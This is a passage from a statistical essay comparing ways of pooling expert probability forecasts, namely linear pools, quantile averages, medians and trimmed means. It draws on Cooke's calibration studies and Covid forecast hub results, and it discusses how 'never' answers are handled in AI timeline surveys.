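| Studies rejected at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Mean informativeness | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Studies with the best combined score | 4 | 5 | 40 |

Quantile averaging failed in 57% of the studies, and in nearly a third it failed too badly for chance to be a plausible explanation. In a study of oil with six experts and 20 calibration questions, its statistical accuracy was about 2 in 10 billion, compared with 0.88 for equal-weight probability averaging of the same experts.

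These figures are strong evidence that quantile averages of expert judgments are often too narrow, but weaker evidence that the linear pool has the right width. Many of the panels answered only ten calibration questions. A perfectly calibrated 90% range misses once in ten questions on average, and has a 35% chance of never missing. A range that is far too wide would also never miss, so ten questions are hardly enough to distinguish the two. The wide ranges that let the linear pool pass so often also make it less than half as informative as the other two methods.

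Performance weighting is more impressive because it nearly matches the linear pool's pass rate with ranges as informative as the quantile average's. However, its 40 wins overstate its advantage because Cooke used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to score the result. He refers readers to other work for comparisons on new questions. Applying the method to AI timelines would require questions about AI whose answers the analyst can already check but the experts can't look up.

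Cooke also looked for ways to predict when quantile averaging will fail, and found little. The method's statistical accuracy had rank correlations of only −0.09 with the number of experts, −0.15 with the number of calibration questions and −0.25 with the informativeness of the most informative expert. Experts in the oil study were on average about as informative as those in a study where quantile averaging did well, and in both studies their ranges often failed to overlap. The studies differed in where the true values fell relative to the experts' answers, which nobody can know beforehand.

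He does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. For example, an expert might give distributions for how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, when the analyst wants one for 15 km. The linear pool of the two could be wider than the forecast for 20 km, which makes no sense. Averaging the quantiles gives a sensible intermediate curve. In a timelines survey, the equivalent would be to use one person's forecasts for an easier and a harder version of a milestone to estimate their forecast for a version in between.

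### Covid deaths and the directions in between

Epidemic forecasts are useful here because many teams forecast the same quantities every week and the outcomes are soon known. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* reports that simple linear pools tend to produce short-term forecasts that are too wide. For longer-term Covid projections, where the individual models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best. The same pooling rule can produce forecasts that are too wide at one horizon and about right at another, depending on how well the individual forecasters judge their own uncertainty.

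Taylor and Meng directly compared probability averaging with quantile averaging, using forecasts of weekly Covid deaths for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead and came from 74 successive weeks. Taylor and Meng also tested their own method, angular averaging, in which an angle of 0° is quantile averaging and 90° is probability averaging. The scores below approximate the CRPS and are in deaths, with lower scores being better.

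| Rule | United States | 17 states with most deaths | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 949.1 | 69.2 | 52.6 |
| Quantile averaging | 897.3 | 80.1 | 55.5 |
| Angular averaging, angle fitted to past data | 903.3 | 68.5 | 51.5 |
| Angular averaging, fixed at 67.5° | 898.9 | 70.2 | 51.9 |

Quantile averaging was about 5% better for the national figure and 16% worse for the states with the most deaths, even though the disease, the period and many of the forecasting teams were the same. The compromise was never much worse than the better of the two extremes. When Taylor and Meng measured each series relative to its own baseline to keep large states from dominating, the fitted angle beat probability averaging by only 0.8%.

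The best direction for averaging can also vary along a single curve. In the Covid data, quantile averaging did better than probability averaging at the extreme upper percentiles but worse over most of the distribution. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, therefore let the slope change gradually from one end of the curve to the other. Their "radial averaging" can average horizontally in the tails and vertically in the middle, or the reverse. It can also produce a forecast narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool.

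Another approach is to keep averaging at fixed years but correct the width afterwards. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, study forecasts of when something will happen, in their case the first hard freeze of the autumn in Norway and nearby regions. This is closer in form to an AI timeline than a count of deaths is, since some of the weather simulations end before any freeze occurs. One of their methods, Gaussian pooling, can be written for equal weights as

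F_G(t) = Φ( [(1/k) Σ Φ⁻¹(F_i(t)) − μ] / σ )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative curve. The analyst converts each expert's probability to a number of standard deviations from the mean, averages these numbers, and then uses μ and σ to shift and stretch the result. With μ at 0 and σ at 1, the experts who said 2040 and 2060 give a normal distribution centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years, as under quantile averaging. Setting σ to 2 doubles the standard deviation to 10 years.

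All of these methods replace the choice of rule with parameters that can be estimated from past outcomes. Cunen and colleagues estimate μ and σ from earlier forecasts and freezes, and Taylor and Meng choose their angle from earlier weeks of deaths. Nobody can do this for HLMI, because it has no past outcomes. An analyst could borrow a setting from forecasts of narrower AI tasks that have resolved, but would have to assume that experts misjudge their uncertainty about those tasks and about HLMI in the same way. When there are no data, Taylor and Meng suggest an angle of 45°, or one that puts the pooled standard deviation halfway between those of the two standard rules. For the experts at 2040 and 2060, that halfway standard deviation is about 8 years.

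### Private errors and shared errors

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles depends on whether the experts are overconfident and whether they make the same mistakes. People often consider only the first factor, saying that probability averaging suits overconfident experts and quantile averaging suits calibrated ones. Gneiting and Ranjan make a similar point about probability averaging, explaining that the linear pool often succeeds in practice because individual forecasts are frequently too narrow and pooling widens them.

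Suppose each expert's central date misses the true date by the sum of two errors. One is shared by all the experts and has variance c². The other is private to each expert and has variance p². Every expert states a standard deviation of σ. Averaging k experts' central dates shrinks the private errors but leaves the shared one untouched, so the expected squared error of the average is

c² + p²/k

The two rules imply these variances:

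Quantile averaging: σ²

Probability averaging (on average): σ² + p²(k − 1)/k

The table covers five hypothetical experts who each state a standard deviation of 5 years and whose private errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. It gives the typical error of their average date, with and without a shared error, and the standard deviation each rule would report.

| | No shared error | Shared error of 10 years |
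|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the average date | 4.5 years | 11.0 years |
| Quantile averaging reports | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Probability averaging reports | 10.2 years | 10.2 years |

The experts are overconfident in both columns, since their private errors alone are twice as large as their forecasts imply. When they share no error, their mistakes mostly cancel and quantile averaging gets the width about right. Probability averaging gets it about right when they share an error of 10 years. The experts' answers don't reveal which case applies, because a shared error moves all the answers together without changing how far apart they are. This fits Cooke's failure to find warning signs, and could help explain why quantile averaging did well with professional economists and badly with so many of his panels.

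The linear pool has the right width in the second case partly by luck. It is wider because the experts disagree, but their disagreement reflects private errors and doesn't measure the error they share. If the experts all read the same flawed paper and agreed on a date, the linear pool would be as narrow and as wrong as the quantile average.

AI researchers probably share large errors, because they read much of the same work and extrapolate from many of the same trends. In the ESPAI results, the choice of question format alone moved the pooled HLMI date by 17 years, which is direct evidence of one shared influence. The format affects everyone who sees it, so surveying more people doesn't remove the effect. Researchers surely also have private information, about their own specialties or their employers' unpublished results, which is a reason to think the linear pool is somewhat too wide. But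 using a quantile average means assuming that the experts' disagreement adds nothing to the uncertainty, and Cooke's results suggest that this is the riskier assumption for a question with so little feedback.

The linear pool also has an advantage in describing what experts think. If half of a panel expects a milestone around 2040 and half around 2060, the linear pool shows both groups, while the quantile average describes a consensus around 2050 that doesn't exist. *Forecast combinations* notes that recruiting forecasters with diverse views tends to improve a single pooled estimate but can also make the linear pool's distribution too wide.

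### Years have no upper limit

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so in a linear pool of k experts, no single expert can move the result by more than 1/k at any date. In a panel of five, that is 20 percentage points. One expert can move a mean of years by any amount, because the year they give has no upper limit.

In the five-expert panel, A, B, C and D have 50% years of 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2080, which average to 2051. Even if E replaces "never" with a finite but remote date, that one answer can distort the quantile average. If E says 2500, the panel's mean 50% year becomes 2141, later than any of the other four experts' dates. Each further century E adds moves the mean another 20 years, so an answer of 12000 gives a mean of 4041.

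The change from 2500 to 12000 barely affects the linear pool's probability for 2050. E gives only a 2% chance by 2050, so even cutting that to zero lowers the panel's probability from 46.4% to 46.0%. The two rules still produce the same mean date, so E shifts the mean equally under both. But E's remote dates fall in the far tail of the linear pool and hardly affect its 50% year, whereas they do move the 50% year under quantile averaging.

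Cooke's data show how inaccurate averaging experts' medians can be when quantities vary over a wide range. With equal weights, the median of the linear pool missed by an average of 3.8 times the true value, while the average of the experts' medians missed by 1,472 times the true value. A few enormous misses account for most of the larger figure. The geometric means of the errors, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were 0.43 and 0.63 times the true value, so averaging medians was still worse, but by much less.

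An analyst can limit the problem by averaging the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the years. Counting from 2026, the first four experts expect to wait 9, 14, 24 and 54 years. Their pooled 50% year is then 2046, and adding an expert who says 2500 moves it to 2064 instead of 2141. The result of averaging years therefore depends on the scale, and on a log scale it also depends on the year the count starts from. Averaging probabilities gives the same curve on any scale, because the chance of arrival by 2050 is the same however one measures the wait.

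## Medians and trimmed averages

With an odd number of experts, taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, so an analyst who uses medians does not have to choose between combining probabilities and combining years. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) showed that the two medians agree under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng found that taking the median along any slanted line between the vertical and horizontal also gives the same curve.

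Adamczewski used the median in his reanalysis of ESPAI only for convenience. He rates the effect of this choice on the pooled curve as high, and his confidence that the median improves on the mean as very low.

### Why the two medians agree

Suppose there are 2m + 1 experts, so that m + 1 is a bare majority, and every expert's curve rises without flat stretches. Write M(t) for the median of their probabilities at year t, and Q(p) for the median of their years at probability p. Then these four statements are equivalent:

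M(t) ≥ p

At least m + 1 experts have F_i(t) ≥ p

At least m + 1 experts have F_i⁻¹(p) ≤ t

Q(p) ≤ t

The first two are equivalent because the middle of 2m + 1 numbers is at least p exactly when m + 1 of them are. The second and third are equivalent because a rising curve has reached p by year t exactly when the year in which it reaches p is no later than t. The last step uses the same reasoning as the first, with years in place of probabilities. The median curve therefore reaches p by year t exactly when a majority of the experts' curves do. In the five-expert panel, A, B and C have reached 50% by 2050 and D and E have not, so the median probability for 2050 is 0.50 and the median 50% year is 2050.

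The curves have to keep rising so that each probability corresponds to a single year. If a curve stays at 40% for a decade, every year in that decade corresponds to 40%, but always taking the first one solves the problem.

With an even number of experts, analysts usually average the two middle answers, and the result again depends on whether they take the median of the probabilities or of the years. For the two experts who said 2040 and 2060, the median is simply the mean. The median of their probabilities is therefore the linear pool, which gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2040, while the median of their years is the quantile average, which gives 2%. In a survey of hundreds of people, the two middle answers are usually so close that the choice makes no practical difference. Analysts can also avoid the problem by always taking the higher of the two middle probabilities and the earlier of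 the two middle years. Both methods then give the same curve, which reaches any probability p as soon as half of the experts' curves do.

Unlike a median, a trimmed mean can give different forecasts depending on whether the analyst averages probabilities or years. The median is one expert's answer, and the same expert is in the middle either way. A trimmed mean averages several answers, so it depends on the distances between them, which differ between years and probabilities. Dropping A and E from the panel leaves probabilities of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.15 for 2050, with a mean of 0.45. The remaining 50% years are 2040, 2050 and 2080, with a mean of 2057. If B, C and D have normal curves that fit those numbers, with a standard deviation of 20 years for C, the trimmed average of probabilities reaches 50% in 2053 rather than 2057.

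### Trimming step by step

An analyst who trims a set of forecasts has to decide what to rank, how much to drop, and whether to drop it from the ends or the middle of the ranking.

The analyst can rank the experts' probabilities at each year, their years at each probability, or their whole curves, for example by mean date. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference with five models that predict a number of cases. Models A to D have means of 100, 110, 120 and 130 and a standard deviation of 10. Model E has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 30. If the highest and lowest are trimmed, ranking whole curves by their means drops A and E everywhere. Ranking the probabilities at each value also drops A and E at 130 cases, but at 100 cases it drops A and D, because E's larger standard deviation gives it a higher probability of fewer than 100 cases than D, despite its higher mean. Ranking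 at each value therefore tends to keep some information from more forecasters.

The share to drop depends partly on the size of the panel. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, round down the number of answers removed from each end, so a 20% trim removes the five highest and five lowest of 50 answers but removes nothing from a panel of five. With five experts, the smallest exterior trim that has any effect removes the highest and lowest answers, which is 40% of the total.

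*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) explains why exterior trimming narrows a linear pool and interior trimming widens it. The pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Exterior trimming drops the earliest and latest forecasts, which reduces the variance of the means. Interior trimming increases it by dropping the central forecasts, which are closest to the overall mean.

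Suppose five experts give normal curves centered on 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. All the rules below agree on a 50% year of 2050, but their widths differ by a factor of four:

| Rule, applied to probabilities | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.0 years | 2044–2056 |
| Exterior trim, one from each end | 9.6 years | 2037–2063 |
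| Linear pool | 15.0 years | 2030–2070 |
| Interior trim, middle one dropped | 16.6 years | 2029–2071 |
| Interior trim, middle three dropped | 20.6 years | 2026–2074 |

The median pool here is the forecast of the expert who said 2050. When all the experts are equally uncertain, the median has the same width as the quantile average, and disagreement between the experts doesn't widen it. Cooke's warning that quantile averages of expert judgments are often too narrow therefore probably applies to medians too.

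Exterior trimming narrows the pool only if the analyst trims probabilities. If the analyst trims the years at each quantile level instead, the experts at 2040, 2050 and 2060 remain, and their quantile average still has a standard deviation of 5 years. To change the width of a forecast made of quantiles, the analyst must trim the two ends of the intervals differently. Dropping the earliest lower bounds and the latest upper bounds narrows the pooled interval, and dropping the latest lower bounds and the earliest upper bounds widens it. Taylor and Taylor take these rules from Park and Budescu (2015), who showed in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* that several simple rules for pooling intervals can reduce people's usual overconfidence.

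### Which experts each rule suits

Hora and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated. The percentile argument for the linear pool's underconfidence also explains this. Suppose the outcome's percentiles in the experts' forecasts are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The outcome's percentile is the mean of these in the linear pool and their median in the median pool. The median of a few such numbers varies more than their mean, so fewer outcomes fall near the middle of the median pool's forecast. With three such experts, both pools' 80% intervals are too wide, but the median pool's is less so, containing the outcome 94% of the time compared with 99% for the linear pool's.

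That advantage depends on the experts being calibrated. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) found that in pools of overconfident forecasters, the mean's intervals contained the outcome too often and the median's too rarely, so they recommend a trimmed average in between. They tested it on random forests, a machine-learning method that pools hundreds of overconfident decision trees, and trimming significantly improved the forecasts on several standard data sets.

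Jose and colleagues recommend exterior trimming when experts' central forecasts are far apart, because the linear pool then tends to be too wide. They recommend interior trimming when experts are overconfident and largely agree. In their tests on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, trimmed pools could beat the plain linear pool.

AI researchers probably share a large error in their forecasts of dates. If so, the linear pool may already have about the right width, and exterior trimming would make it too narrow, even though the researchers' wide disagreement seems to call for trimming.

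### Means, medians and trimmed pools in the pandemic

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides one of the largest tests of medians against means. It collected weekly forecasts from university, company and government teams, which submitted sets of quantiles for one to four weeks ahead. The hub averaged these at first, then switched to medians in July 2020.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report the experiments behind that decision in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They compared the rules during development, then fixed their methods on May 3, 2021 and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. For most combinations of period and target, the equal-weight median had better average and worst-case scores than the equal-weight mean, often by a large margin. The median was also generally better in a parallel test on European countries.

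In most weeks the two rules scored about the same. The mean's average score was worse because it sometimes failed badly, usually when one team submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths that it later reassigned to earlier dates. Some models reacted so strongly that teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

Taylor and Taylor tested a wider set of rules on the hub's death forecasts, which came from 60 models and covered the United States as a whole and 51 states (counting the District of Columbia). They scored 74 weeks of forecasts for weekly deaths and 78 weeks for cumulative deaths. Their "symmetric trimming" is exterior trimming as defined here, applied to quantiles. The table also includes their two rules for changing the width of intervals, and Taylor and Meng's score for the linear pool. Lower scores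 are better.

| Rule | Weekly deaths, United States | Weekly deaths, 17 states with most deaths | Weekly deaths, all 52 series | Cumulative deaths, all 52 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 897.3 | 80.1 | 55.5 | 234 |
| Median | 914.4 | 68.1 | 51.6 | 143 |
| Exterior trimming | 912.7 | 78.8 | 55.1 | 151 |
| Trimming to narrow intervals | 924.7 | 114.0 | 67.2 | 207 |
| Trimming to widen intervals | 907.9 | 86.2 | 57.6 | 226 |
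| Linear pool | 949.1 | 69.2 | 52.6 | – |

For weekly deaths, the median was about 7% better than quantile averaging across all series, but 2% worse for the national total. For cumulative deaths, it was about 40% better, and exterior trimming did nearly as well.

Most of that larger advantage came from a limited number of bad forecasts. The median beat quantile averaging on cumulative deaths by 9% in the first half of the period and by 66% in the second half. When Taylor and Taylor combined only compartmental models, which simulate people moving between groups such as susceptible and infected, the mean and the median were almost equally accurate. In an earlier study, which used a different set of models and covered cumulative deaths up to January 2021, they had found that the mean generally beat the median. They conclude that the ranking depends on the number of outlying forecasts.

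These results are weaker evidence about ESPAI than they look. In both papers, the "mean" is an average of quantiles, which is far more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the average of probabilities, or linear pool, that ESPAI uses. The median is the same whether it is taken across quantiles or probabilities, so the relevant comparison is between the median and the linear pool. Taylor and Meng's scores for quantile averaging of weekly deaths match Taylor and Taylor's exactly in all three columns, so the two papers evidently used the same forecasts. On those forecasts, the median beat the linear pool by 2% across all series, 2% in the worst-hit states and 4% nationally. These gains are small, and the forecasters received feedback every week.

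Longer-range projections are more like forecasts of AI timelines. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked four to nine teams at a time to project the pandemic 12 to 52 weeks ahead under stated assumptions, such as how many people would be vaccinated. From the fourth round, the hub used a linear pool that dropped the highest and lowest values. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) that this trimmed pool beat both the untrimmed linear pool and the median. They scored only the 31% of projections whose assumptions had stayed close to reality, because errors in the others could have come from the assumptions rather than the models.

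The typical individual model's 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases only 40% of the time, compared with 79% for the trimmed pool, which is still too low. Without trimming, the pool would generally have been wider, so trimming probably helped by removing stray projections rather than by correcting the width. Taking the median would have produced intervals about as wide as those of the individual models, which were badly overconfident. This is the best evidence available here that a pool should keep some disagreement when overconfident forecasters predict months ahead.

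### The informed minority

Trimming may remove the forecasters who are right. Ray and colleagues give an example from July 2021, when the Delta variant was starting to spread. Only one model in the US hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth in cases, and it had the best score by a substantial margin. A single forecast like this barely changes a median. Ray and colleagues also warn against screening out extreme forecasts before pooling, because at times during exponential growth only one or two models were right.

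But the same model kept predicting growth as the Delta wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, was among the few to predict the rise of Omicron, but its forecasts were then too high near the peak. Pools that weighted models by recent accuracy did badly on cases because they gave these models more weight just as their accuracy fell. Limiting any one model to about 20% or 30% of the weight helped a lot. Weighting by recent accuracy worked better for deaths, where a few models were consistently good.

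Informed minorities exist, but even with weekly scores the hub struggled to tell when to trust them. A linear pool doesn't require identifying them. If one expert in ten is sure that a milestone is close, that expert adds ten percentage points to the pooled probability whether or not anyone believes them, but a mistaken expert adds just as much.

Simulations that favor trimming often assume that the outlier is wrong. Howerton and colleagues added an outlying model to four others in a simulated epidemic and found that the trimmed linear pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes for peak cases. They had deliberately set the outlier's transmission rate outside the range of the simulated truths, so the result shows that trimming helps when the extreme forecast is wrong. They note that the treatment of outliers may depend on whether the outliers reflect technical errors or real scientific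 uncertainty.

Surveys contain both mistaken and sincere extreme answers. Once the analyst has corrected mistakes such as calendar years entered as waiting times, many of the remaining extreme answers are probably sincere, and trimming them removes real disagreement. There is also little need to guard against any one person's answer in a linear pool of hundreds, because it barely changes the result.

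The median also has the weakness of ignoring how extreme the minority's answers are. Suppose five of nine experts give a milestone a 1% chance by 2030 and the other four give it 2%. The median is 1% and the mean is 1.4%. If those four change their answers to 60%, the median is still 1%, while the mean rises to 27%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival would want to know about that change.

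In ESPAI, the median pool starts below the mean and later overtakes it for all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, so the median curve is steeper. Most respondents give FAOL a very low probability by 2040, but a minority give it a high one, which raises the mean and barely changes the median. By 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that it will have happened, but a minority doubt it, which lowers the mean and again barely changes the median.

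Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, criticizes plain means as well as medians and trimmed means because none of them can fall outside the range of the experts' forecasts, even when the combined evidence points outside it, as with the two experts who both said 2045 for different reasons. Trimming narrows the range further.

Respondents can rarely shift the median by exaggerating. If B wants to cause alarm and reports 1.00 for 2050 instead of 0.70, the panel's mean rises from 0.46 to 0.52, but its median stays at 0.50 because B was already above it. This matters most when the aim is to represent opinion fairly, and when respondents know that their answers will make headlines.

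### Divided opinion and late choices

A median is stable when many experts are near the middle. When opinion splits into two camps, a single person can decide the result. Suppose nine experts give either a 5% or a 95% chance that a milestone arrives by 2050, and one of them changes sides:

| Rule | Four say 95%, five say 5% | Five say 95%, four say 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45% | 55% |
| Exterior trim, one from each end | 44% | 56% |
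| Exterior trim, three from each end | 35% | 65% |
| Median | 5% | 95% |

Heavier trimming makes the jump bigger. Dates jump in the same way. If five of nine experts give normal curves centered around 2040 and four give curves centered around 2060, all with standard deviations of 5 years, the median pool's 50% year is close to 2040. If one expert then moves from the earlier group to the later one, the median pool's 50% year jumps to about 2060, while the linear pool's moves only from 2046 to 2054.

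Adamczewski found a split like this in the answers on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had probabilities near 0 and another near 1. About 774 people answered the question, so sampling alone gives the share in either camp a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. If the camps are almost equal in size, repeating the survey could move the median a long way even if researchers' views stayed the same. He saw no such strong split for HLMI, so its median should be steadier. An analyst can check this by resampling the answers with replacement many times and recomputing the median each time. A large spread in these medians means that few respondents are near the middle.

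A trimmed mean has a different weakness, because it can depend heavily on the share of answers trimmed. Suppose ten experts put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 27%. Dropping one answer from each end gives 21%, dropping two gives 14%, and dropping three gives 10%, which is also the median. An analyst who tries several shares can therefore choose among results from 10% to 27%, and could describe any of the trimmed ones as a standard correction for outliers.

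Taylor and Taylor chose the share of forecasts to trim for each location from its earlier weeks of forecasts and deaths, then scored that choice on later weeks, so the share wasn't fitted to the data used to score it. For a milestone with no past outcomes, the analyst can announce the share before looking at the data, or plot the pooled probability for every share from no trimming up to the median.

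## What to do with "never"

A median depends only on the order of the answers, so "never" can be ranked last, but averaging the years requires a number for every answer. Analysts have handled "never" by discarding it or replacing it with a figure as large as 100 million years. How many "never" answers they get depends heavily on the questionnaire.

### How "never" gets into the data

The oldest method ranks "never" after every date. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six expert panels run for the RAND Corporation on subjects such as automation, space and weapons. The time axis on its charts ended at "never", so a median or quartile could also be "never". For a military force on the Moon, the lower quartile was 1999 and the median was "never".

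For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Like ESPAI, they called this HLMI, but their definition sets a lower bar. At each level, respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never". Of the 170 respondents, 1.2% ticked "never" at the 10% level, 4.1% at 50% and 16.5% at 90%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means.

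*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reused their definition and three levels but offered eight options: years from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" and "never". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) let respondents give any number of years, treated answers above 5,000 years as "never", and discarded them.

ESPAI has no box for "never", but some people typed "never" or "infinity" into a field meant for a number, and Grace and colleagues changed these entries to 100,000,000 years. The averages of the raw answers that Adamczewski published show that very few people gave such answers. At the 90% level for HLMI, the mean was about 457,000 years, which is what four answers of 100 million years produce when averaged over the 875 people who had this format. At the 50% level, the mean was about 1,310 years. A single "never" would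 have raised it above 114,000, so nobody can have typed one there.

About one respondent in 220 typed "never" at the 90% level in ESPAI, while one in six ticked the "never" box in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Differences between the samples and AI's progress by 2023 may explain some of the gap, but ESPAI's milestone was also harder, which should have led more people to answer "never". I expect much of the gap arose because ESPAI had no "never" box.

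Respondents asked about fixed years can't answer "never", but they can give a probability of 0%. For FAOL, at least 15% of them gave a 0% chance even within 50 years. Some presumably meant "never" and others "after more than 50 years", but their answers don't show which.

Two surveys asked directly about the possibility of "never". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, and also for the probability that none ever will. The median probability of "never" was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, and the means were 29% and 37%. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar two-part question about AGI.

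| Survey | How a respondent could express "never" | What the analysts did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer | The last point on the time scale | Ranked it last |
| Müller and Bostrom | A box at each probability level | Left it out of medians and means |
| Walsh | The last of eight options | Read the median off the cumulative distribution of answers |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Any number above 5,000 years | Discarded it |
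| ESPAI, fixed probabilities | Typing the word into a number field | Replaced it with 100 million years |
| ESPAI, fixed years | 0% at every horizon | Fitted a curve to the zeros |
| Dreksler and colleagues | A separate probability of "never" | Reported it separately |
| LEAP | The probability of AGI before 2100 | Reported it beside the conditional year |

### One "never" in a panel of five

Four of the five experts on the panel give 50% years of 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2080, and E answers "never". The table shows the pooled 50% year under several ways of treating E's answer. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the waiting times, counted from 2026, and converting the result back to a year.

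| Treatment of E's answer | Median | Mean, one answer trimmed from each end | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 2045 | 2045 | 2051 | 2046 |
| Replace it with 2100 | 2050 | 2057 | 2061 | 2052 |
| Replace it with 1,000 years | 2050 | 2057 | 2246 | 2070 |
| Replace it with 100 million years | 2050 | 2057 | about 20 million | 2465 |
| Rank it last, with no number | 2050 | 2057 | none | none |

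The choice of code for "never" doesn't change the median or the trimmed mean, because both use only the fact that E comes last. For the trimmed mean, this holds only if trimming removes every "never" answer. With two such answers in a panel of five, trimming one answer from each end would leave one "never" in the average.

Averaging logarithms is a good compromise for ordinary late dates, but with "never" the pooled wait still grows with the number of years used to code the answer, only more slowly. In a panel of five, each tenfold increase in the code multiplies the pooled wait by the fifth root of ten, about 1.6. Going from 1,000 years to 100 million is five such increases, so the pooled wait grows from 44 years to 439, even though nothing in E's answer favors one code over the other.

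Replacing "never" with 2100 is a form of winsorizing. The results look sensible only because the analyst has moved E's answer to within 20 years of D's. Using 2200 instead would raise the mean from 2061 to 2081.

Dropping E avoids inventing a number, but it is the only treatment in the table that changes the median. It also raises the panel's mean chance of arrival by 2050 from 46% to 57.5%. E's answer is informative about the milestone even though it contains no date, and without it the forecast includes only the four people who expect the milestone.

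### What dropping does to a published median

Suppose a share d of respondents say "never" and the analyst drops them. The published median is then the middle of the remaining 1 − d, which is the date that only (1 − d)/2 of all respondents had reached. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, if everyone who didn't tick the box gave a year, the figures are:

| Probability level | Ticked "never" | Published median | Share of all respondents at or before that year |
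|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 2022 | 49% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2040 | 48% |
| 90% | 16.5% | 2075 | 42% |

Dropping the "never" answers hardly changes the median date at the 10% level or the much-quoted 50% level, but it makes the 90% date too early, because the median respondent overall is at the 60th percentile of those who gave a year. The published results therefore make experts look more confident than they were that HLMI would arrive this century.

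Walsh's medians for the 90% level were later, at 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts. His experts gave later dates at the 50% level too, so the samples clearly differ, but keeping "never" in the ranking would also push the 90% dates later. The last dated option was 2100, so interpolating either median requires an end date for "after 2100", which the paper doesn't give.

The bias also varies between milestones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about five scenarios, from AI that can do 50% of human tasks to a single broadly capable system that can do 99% of them. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, fifteen gave at least one answer above 5,000 years. All fifteen did so for both 99% scenarios, but only five did for the 50% scenario. Discarding these answers removes 9% of the sample from the hardest questions and 3% from the easiest, which makes the hardest milestones look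 closer in time to the others than the respondents thought.

If a cutoff treats answers above 5,000 years as "never" and drops them, an answer of 5,001 years has no effect on the mean, while an answer of 4,000 years adds about 27 years to the mean of a 150-person sample. Gruetzemacher and colleagues limited this effect by using a median to pool their fitted curves.

### Never mass

With probabilities, "never" needs no code. Write s for the never mass, the probability that the milestone doesn't happen at all, and G(t) for the chance that it has arrived by year t, given that it happens at some point. The overall curve is

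F(t) = (1 − s) × G(t)

G rises to 1, so F levels off at 1 − s. To find the year in which F reaches p, set (1 − s) × G(t) equal to p and solve:

F⁻¹(p) = G⁻¹( p / (1 − s) ), for p below 1 − s

In words, the overall 50% year is a later quantile of the conditional curve.

| Never mass | Where the overall 50% year falls on the conditional curve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 71% |
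| 40% | 83% |
| Over 50% | Nowhere |

Each additional point of "never" mass moves the quantile further than the last. The first ten points move it by about 6 points, and going from 30% to 40% moves it by 12. Those 12 points are also at the end of the curve, where each point usually adds more years.

When several experts each assign some probability to "never", a linear pool levels off at 1 minus the mean of those probabilities, and a median pool at 1 minus their median. If each researcher's curve in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues levelled off at 1 minus their stated chance of "never", the linear pool would stop at 71% and the median pool at 90%. The gap comes from a minority who think it very likely that AI will never have subjective experience.

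The formula also makes ticks in Müller and Bostrom's "never" box easier to interpret. A tick at the 90% level means that the person's curve never reaches 90%, so their probability of "never" is above 10%. A tick at 50% means a probability above 50%, and a tick at 10% means one above 90%. At least 21 of the 28 people who ticked the box at the 90% level did not tick it at 50%, so most of them were not predicting that HLMI would never come.

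These counts put bounds on the average never mass, assuming that everyone who ticked "never" at one level also ticked it at every higher level. Then 142 people have a never mass between 0% and 10%, 21 between 10% and 50%, five between 50% and 90%, and two above 90%. The mean is about 4% using the bottom of each range and about 18% using the top. A linear pool of this survey would therefore level off somewhere between 82% and 96%, which the published medians at the three levels don't show.

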